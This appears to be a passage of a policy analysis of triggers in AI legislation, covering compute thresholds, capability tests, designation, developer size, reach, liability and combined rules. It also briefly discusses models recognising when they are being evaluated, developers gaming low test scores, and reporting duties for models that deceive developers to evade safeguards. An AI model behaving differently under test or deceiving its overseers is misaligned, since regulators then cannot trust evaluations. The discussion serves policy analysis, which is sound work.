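| Technique | Example | Failure it can correct | Fastest change | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | EU AI Act | Over- and under-inclusion | Usually three months after adoption | Number stays |
| Review and report | California's SB 53 | Any, if the legislature agrees | About a year | Number stays |
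| Approval by Congress | Hawley and Blumenthal bill | Over- and under-inclusion | As long as a new law takes | Number stays |
| Decree | South Korea's AI Basic Act | Over- and under-inclusion | A few months | Number stays |
| Increase only | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Over-inclusion | 180 days after the final rule | Number stays |
| Index | US export rule, January 2025 | Over-inclusion | Immediate | Number rises |
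| Expiry date | Hawley and Blumenthal bill | Any | Seven years | Law ends |

None of these provisions is known to have changed a compute threshold that was in force. This is weak evidence about most of them, because they are too new or never became law. California's first report is not due until 1 January 2027. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists annual deadlines up to 2039 and no filings so far.

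The EU is the more informative case. The Commission has had the power to change the threshold since August 2024, and the duties have applied since August 2025, but it has not made a change. Staff shortages don't obviously explain this, since Uuk counts more than 125 people at the AI Office and a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to advise it. The Commission did raise its lower threshold tenfold within a few months, but that number was in draft guidelines, so the change needed no delegated act and no company had yet relied on the old figure.

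Officials may have left the 10^25 threshold unchanged because they concluded that covering more models than the drafters expected was better than covering too few. But outsiders can't tell such a decision from an oversight unless officials publish their reasons. The FRONTIER Act would address this with a modest requirement. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to decide whether an increase was warranted and publish the decision and its basis. Two years is still a long time for AI. At the average rate, the largest training run would grow about 19-fold in that time, and a new rule would then need at least another 180 days to take effect.

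An older American threshold shows that governments do use these powers when companies push them to. A 1997 defence law required exporters to notify the government before sending computers faster than 2,000 million theoretical operations a second to countries such as China and Russia. The president could raise the threshold, but each increase had to wait 180 days after a report to Congress, which later cut the wait to 60 days. Ordinary business computers kept exceeding the threshold, and manufacturers complained that they were losing sales. By 2002 Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush had raised it in several steps to 190,000 million, 95 times the original figure.

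Those changes were all increases, as one would expect, since companies have little reason to complain about a threshold that misses too many models. In ordinary years, a power to move the threshold either way may therefore work much like a power only to raise it. But after a serious incident with a small model, the Commission or the South Korean government could lower its threshold within months, while an Under Secretary under the July bill would have to wait for Congress.

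A duty to update might help with the rest. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to issue new regulations every year, so failing to revisit the definition would have broken the law. Agencies do miss deadlines, as the Commission did with its guidelines on high-risk systems. But in the US, a campaign group that can show it has been harmed can often ask a court to enforce a deadline, whereas it can rarely make an official use an optional power.

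## Triggers that do not depend on a compute number

Updating a compute threshold doesn't help with a model that is dangerous for reasons other than the size of its training run. Lawmakers and scholars have proposed other triggers, including test results, an official's decision, the developer's size, the number of users and harm itself. The US government adopted one of these triggers in a June 2026 executive order that contains no compute figure.

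### The 2026 executive order

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, uses measured capability as its trigger. It told security agencies to develop a classified process for assessing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a particular model qualifies.

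The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

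A trigger like this covers a model only if it is good at breaking into networks, whatever its size. Keeping the benchmark classified makes it harder for developers to train their models on the questions. But unlike with a compute threshold, a company can't work out before training whether its model will qualify. The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so the definition would miss a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

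The secrecy soon extended beyond the test questions to the framework itself. The administration finalised the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed which models it covers among the things outsiders did not know. He called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, despite the order's wording. Hashim and colleagues similarly describe the licences in Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act as in effect a formal version of what the administration already does.

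Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that only the big companies had read the rules and open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A small company whose model might qualify therefore had less chance to prepare than its largest competitors. The government could fix much of this by publishing the procedure and a general description of the level, while keeping the questions secret.

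### What a capability test has to settle

In a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues concluded that compute was still the best available measure before deployment. A good test score should track capability better than compute does, but nobody can test a model before it exists, and outsiders need access to the model to check the score.

The score also depends on how someone runs the test. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts to break into a practice network. A tester who allows one attempt will probably record a failure, but one who allows 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92). Better tools or more inference compute could raise the score further. A law that uses a capability test therefore needs to specify these conditions or let a regulator do so, and the right conditions will change as people find better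 ways to use models.

Developers also have an incentive for their models to score low on the test, because a low score lets them avoid legal duties. A developer might give the regulator an early version of its model, or run the test without the tools that customers will use.

A model might also behave differently because it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from both evaluations and real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate an evaluation as more test-like than a real conversation about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. A regulator can therefore no longer assume that a low score shows what the model would do elsewhere, and more realistic tests are more expensive to build. Recognising a test doesn't mean, however, that a model will deliberately do badly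 on it.

Regulators also need people to run the tests. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If a thorough evaluation took six people two months, the unit could complete 36 a year, with no time for other work. At that rate, it could have evaluated every model above 10^25 FLOP released in 2024, when developers released about two a month, but it could not evaluate every general-purpose model, because the compute threshold for those is a hundred times lower.

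Regulators who use a capability trigger therefore need some other way to choose which models to test. Caputo expected this to make the EU's compute threshold more important than the word "presumption" suggests, because the AI Office can't evaluate every model and can at least use the threshold to decide which ones to examine.

A deadline can make the staffing problem worse. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed US framework that would require an evaluation by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before a developer releases a model. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish on time. The institute suggests that with roughly five frontier laboratories, government testing might be faster and more independent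 than a new industry of private assessors.

### Designation by an official

Under a designation rule, an official decides case by case which models or companies the law covers. The official can consider facts that no drafter thought to list, such as an unexpected test result or a break-in at another company. Designation, which the EU allows under Annex XIII, is therefore well suited to unusual models, such as efficient ones below a compute threshold.

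The Commerce Secretary's emergency orders under the July 2026 FRONTIER Act also depend on a decision about a particular model, and they could restrict its development and internal use as well as its release. According to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day. These powers cover unreleased models, but only those trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the Secretary could not use them on a model below that threshold, even one known to be dangerous.

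The main weakness of designation is that an agency has to single out a company by name and then defend the decision. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress let a council of regulators designate individual companies other than banks as important to the stability of the financial system. The council designated AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal judge struck down its designation, partly because the council had not considered the cost to the company. The council lifted GE Capital's designation that year, after the company had shrunk, then AIG's in 2017 and Prudential's in 2018, leaving no companies designated.

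An AI company would have similar reasons to fight designation, and its model might be out of date before the case ended. Designation also works only if the official knows the model exists. For a model kept inside a company, this usually requires a reporting duty, which needs its own trigger.

### The size of the developer

Dean Ball, a policy writer, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that rules for frontier AI should apply to companies rather than to particular models or uses. They suggested a company's spending on AI research and development as one possible trigger. They reasoned that much of the risk comes from what a company does as a whole, such as how it protects model weights and how its staff use unreleased models. A company can train many models in a year, and assessing its security separately for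 each one would make little sense.

Spending is also harder to reduce than the compute used for one model. A developer that splits its training into several smaller runs, or moves effort from pre-training to reasoning training, still has to pay for all of it. The trigger leaves out nearly all startups, an important aim for Ball and Ramakrishnan.

The FRONTIER Act scales a company's duties with its size, but it covers only companies that have trained a frontier model, which the bill defines by compute. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and notify the government of serious incidents. "Large" developers would also need a published safety framework and a yearly independent audit. The few "very large" ones would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their risks continuously. If that organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would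 have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary.

A company counts as "large" only if it has spent $1 billion on AI over three years, so the test is slow to cover companies that grow quickly. Suppose a startup spends $100 million in its first year, $200 million in its second and $600 million in its third. Its total of $900 million is too low to qualify, even though its third-year spending is almost twice the annual average needed. The bill counts spending by affiliates, so the startup couldn't stay below the threshold by splitting into subsidiaries. It could still dispute what counts as AI spending, for example whether to include a data centre that it also uses to serve customers.

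A more serious problem is that small companies can also have capable models. They can distil a leading model or build on an open-weight one for a tiny fraction of $1 billion. A test based only on spending would also cover companies that spend a lot on harmless AI, such as a carmaker working on driver assistance. Company size helps identify who can afford an auditor and who is likely to reach a new capability first, but it doesn't reliably show who has that capability a year later.

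### The number of users

*Reach* measures how many people or businesses use a model. Under Annex XIII of the AI Act, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission's criteria for designating a model include this impact and the number of registered end users, but reaching 10,000 business users doesn't by itself bring the heavier duties. The Joint Research Centre commissioned a study on reach as well as the one by Erben and colleagues on compute.

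China's December 2025 draft on human-like AI services based its trigger more directly on reach, requiring a safety assessment from any service with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

Counting users makes the most sense for harms that are small or rare in any one conversation. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in a million conversations, a service with 10,000 conversations a day will do so about once every three months, and one with 100 million will do so about 100 times a day. Neither training compute nor a test of hacking ability would measure this difference, but the company already counts its users for its own purposes.

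Reach, or the number of users, is a nearly useless trigger for catastrophic harm, because one user may be enough to cause it. Duties based on reach would also begin only after many people had started using the model. An unreleased model has no outside users. The developer of an open-weight model can count downloads, but it can't tell how many users each download led to.

### Liability and duties tied to harm

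A law can also make developers pay for harm their models cause, instead of sorting models in advance. Such a rule treats a distilled model and an enormous one alike. It also means that the developer, who knows the most about its model, has to predict whether the model will be dangerous, rather than the drafter.

Someone who sues a developer for *negligence* must show that it failed to take reasonable care, while under *strict liability* they need only show that the model caused the harm. This matters for frontier AI because outsiders rarely know what precautions a developer took or what others would have done.

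The liability rule in the draft SAFE AI Act covers unintended actions that models take against third parties. It would have suited the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins, because the victims were not customers and the developer had not asked its models to attack anyone. Hashim and colleagues don't say whether victims would have to prove carelessness. The word "unintended" seems to leave out deliberate misuse, such as a criminal telling a model to steal data, although a user could intend an action that the developer did not.

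The November announcement from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, mentioned civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, but not liability. The draft also relies on rules set in advance. It would let CAISI require limits on how fast a company's models gain capabilities, and someone would have to measure those gains. Hashim and colleagues consider timing the draft's biggest problem, because most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months.

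Other proposals set out liability in more detail. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has published a model bill for US states that would impose strict liability on frontier developers. Victims could sue individually or as a group for six years after discovering an injury, and developers could not use contracts to shift the cost to others. A companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), would instead treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It also authorises *joint and several liability*, which would let a victim collect the full amount from any liable company and leave the companies to divide the cost among themselves. This avoids the difficulty of the AI Act's single provider, but the bill would still require showing that a model was defective.

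In a commentary on California's vetoed SB 1047, the Institute for Law & AI argues that developers should ask what would make their systems safe, not just what the rules require. It considers the effect on innovation the strongest objection to strict liability, but replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so a system whose benefits exceed its harms should still be worth building. That reply is weaker if most of the benefits go to other people. A developer that earns $10 million from a model worth $1 billion to society might withdraw it to avoid $20 million in damages.

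A company also can't pay more in damages than it has. Steven Shavell analysed this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a $2 million safety test would reduce the chance of a $500 million accident from 2% to 1%. For a company that can pay the full damages, the test lowers expected damages by $5 million, so it is worth the money. A startup with $50 million can't lose more than that, so the test saves it only $500,000 on average and isn't worth the money. Mandatory insurance would help, since an insurer could insist on the test. But no developer or insurer could pay for the worst accidents that laws on frontier AI try to prevent.

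Ball's (2025) draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, relies more on existing law. It combines transparency duties with the common law, which courts develop through individual cases, and includes a three-year national "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary state rules. Courts can adapt their reasoning to new technology without anyone having to amend a compute threshold, but they decide slowly and only after someone has sued.

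In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and prove causation, but in 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for legislation, including from Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, after the recent incidents with agents. Part of the debate concerns harm during testing, before a company has sold anything.

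Some rules that set thresholds for harm depend on forecasts rather than outcomes. Under the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026, the government could have a model blocked only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. Because the harm has not happened yet, someone has to test the model and predict what people will do with it, so the rule has the same problems as a capability test.

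Reporting duties can depend on events. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report the theft of a model's weights, a loss of control, or a model that deceives its developer to get around safeguards. Deception counts only if it happens outside a designed test and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This type of duty should remain useful as models advance, because recognizing that someone has stolen the weights doesn't require a forecast.

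### Several conditions at once

Legislators often combine triggers, and the effect depends on whether they join them with "and" or "or". According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the June 2026 House draft applied its main duties to developers that had trained a frontier model and had more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's heavier duties work the same way. The EU uses "or", since a model can qualify through its compute or designation.

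Imagine 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous, and two tests that each catch 8 of the dangerous models and 18 of the other 90. If the tests make their mistakes independently, combining them gives these average results:

| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Other models caught |
|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 8 of 10 | 18 of 90 |
| Both tests ("and") | 6.4 of 10 | 3.6 of 90 |
| Either test ("or") | 9.6 of 10 | 32.4 of 90 |

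Joining tests with "and" reduces over-inclusion but increases under-inclusion, while "or" does the opposite. Real tests are less independent than those in the table. Compute and spending tests tend to miss the same models, because large training runs are expensive, so joining them with "or" adds less than the table suggests. Compute and capability tests have less overlap in their mistakes.

A legislature can also use the tests in sequence, with compute deciding which models get a capability test. This requires fewer staff, but capable models that fall below the compute threshold never get the capability test. Regulators need another way to find these models, such as reports from researchers, customers or the companies whose models were copied.

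### Four models and five triggers

The comparison below is original analysis. It applies five triggers to four invented models from late 2026:

- The *distilled model* took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, partly on a stronger model's answers. It is nearly as good at hacking as the best public models. A company that has spent $200 million on AI sells it only as a programming assistant and credibly excludes other uses.
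- The *ordinary model* took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and performs about as well as GPT-4o did in 2024. Its developer has spent $400 million on AI and markets the model as an assistant for everything.
- The *unreleased model* took 3 × 10^27 FLOP, the largest training run so far. It is its developer's strongest model. Staff use it for programming and research, and the company, which has billions in revenue, has no plans to sell it.
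- The *recruitment agent* comes from a firm with 20 employees. The firm connected another company's frontier model to email and applicant databases, without training it further.

The fixed number is the EU's 10^25 FLOP, and the indexed number is a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. A system meets the capability test if it can break into well-defended networks. The size test uses the FRONTIER Act's figures for a "large" developer, but without its compute condition. The use-based rule is the EU's list of high-risk uses, interpreted using the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines. The table shows whether each system meets the trigger, not when the duties would begin.

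| Trigger | Distilled model | Ordinary model | Unreleased model | Recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | No | Yes | Yes | No, only the underlying model |
| Indexed number | No | No | Yes | No, unless the underlying model is large enough |
| Capability test | Yes, if someone tests it | No | Yes, if testing covers internal models | Only if someone tests it with its tools |
| Developer size | No | No | Yes | No, only the underlying model's developer |
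| Use | No | Yes, because of its marketing | No | Yes |

The fixed compute threshold covers the ordinary model, which probably couldn't help someone break into a hospital's network, but not the distilled model, which could. No compute threshold can cover only the distilled model, because any threshold low enough to include it also includes the ordinary one.

The indexed number and the company-size test give the same results for these models, because only a rich company can afford a training run near the largest. They would differ if the owner of the unreleased model also trained a small one, because the size test would still apply to the company but the index would exclude the small model.

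Counting the unreleased model also raises the threshold for everyone else to 3 × 10^26, so a rival's model could no longer be covered by the law because of a model that only one company can use. Counting only released models avoids this, but then the largest training run in the world has no effect on a threshold that is supposed to follow the frontier.

In principle, the capability test is the only trigger that separates the first three models correctly, but both of its "yes" answers depend on someone running the test. The distilled model's developer has no reason to volunteer for testing, and the regulator has no reason to ask for it based on the model's compute or spending. A duty to test before release would never apply to the unreleased model, which needs a test before staff rely on it.

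The 2026 executive order has the same weakness. The NSA could designate the unreleased model, since the order lets developers ask about models still in development. But the government gets its 30 days of access before the developer shares the model with trusted partners, and this developer doesn't plan to share it with anyone.

The use-based rule covers the ordinary model but neither of the models that are good at hacking. The ordinary model is covered because its developer sells it for all uses, which under the draft guidelines includes recruitment. The distilled model's developer excludes recruitment, and the unreleased model's owner uses it for programming, which is not on the list. The rule protects job applicants, as intended, but provides no protection against hacking.

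The agent is the hardest case for the triggers based on models and companies. Its maker has trained nothing and spent little, so the two compute thresholds and the size test don't cover the firm. They may cover the company that supplied the underlying model, but that company doesn't know which databases the firm connected. A capability test of the model alone could also miss what the agent can do with its tools. Only the use-based rule covers the firm, and it does so because the agent screens job applicants. If the firm sold an agent that repaired office networks, that rule probably wouldn't cover it either.

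Liability would apply to any of the four that caused harm, although victims might collect little from the agent's maker. Under joint and several liability, they could also recover damages from the underlying model's developer, if the developer was liable.

The common American combination of a compute threshold and a size test would cover only the unreleased model. Adding "or is capable enough" would also cover the distilled model, provided that someone reported it. Adding more conditions with "and" could not cover it, because they can only exclude models.
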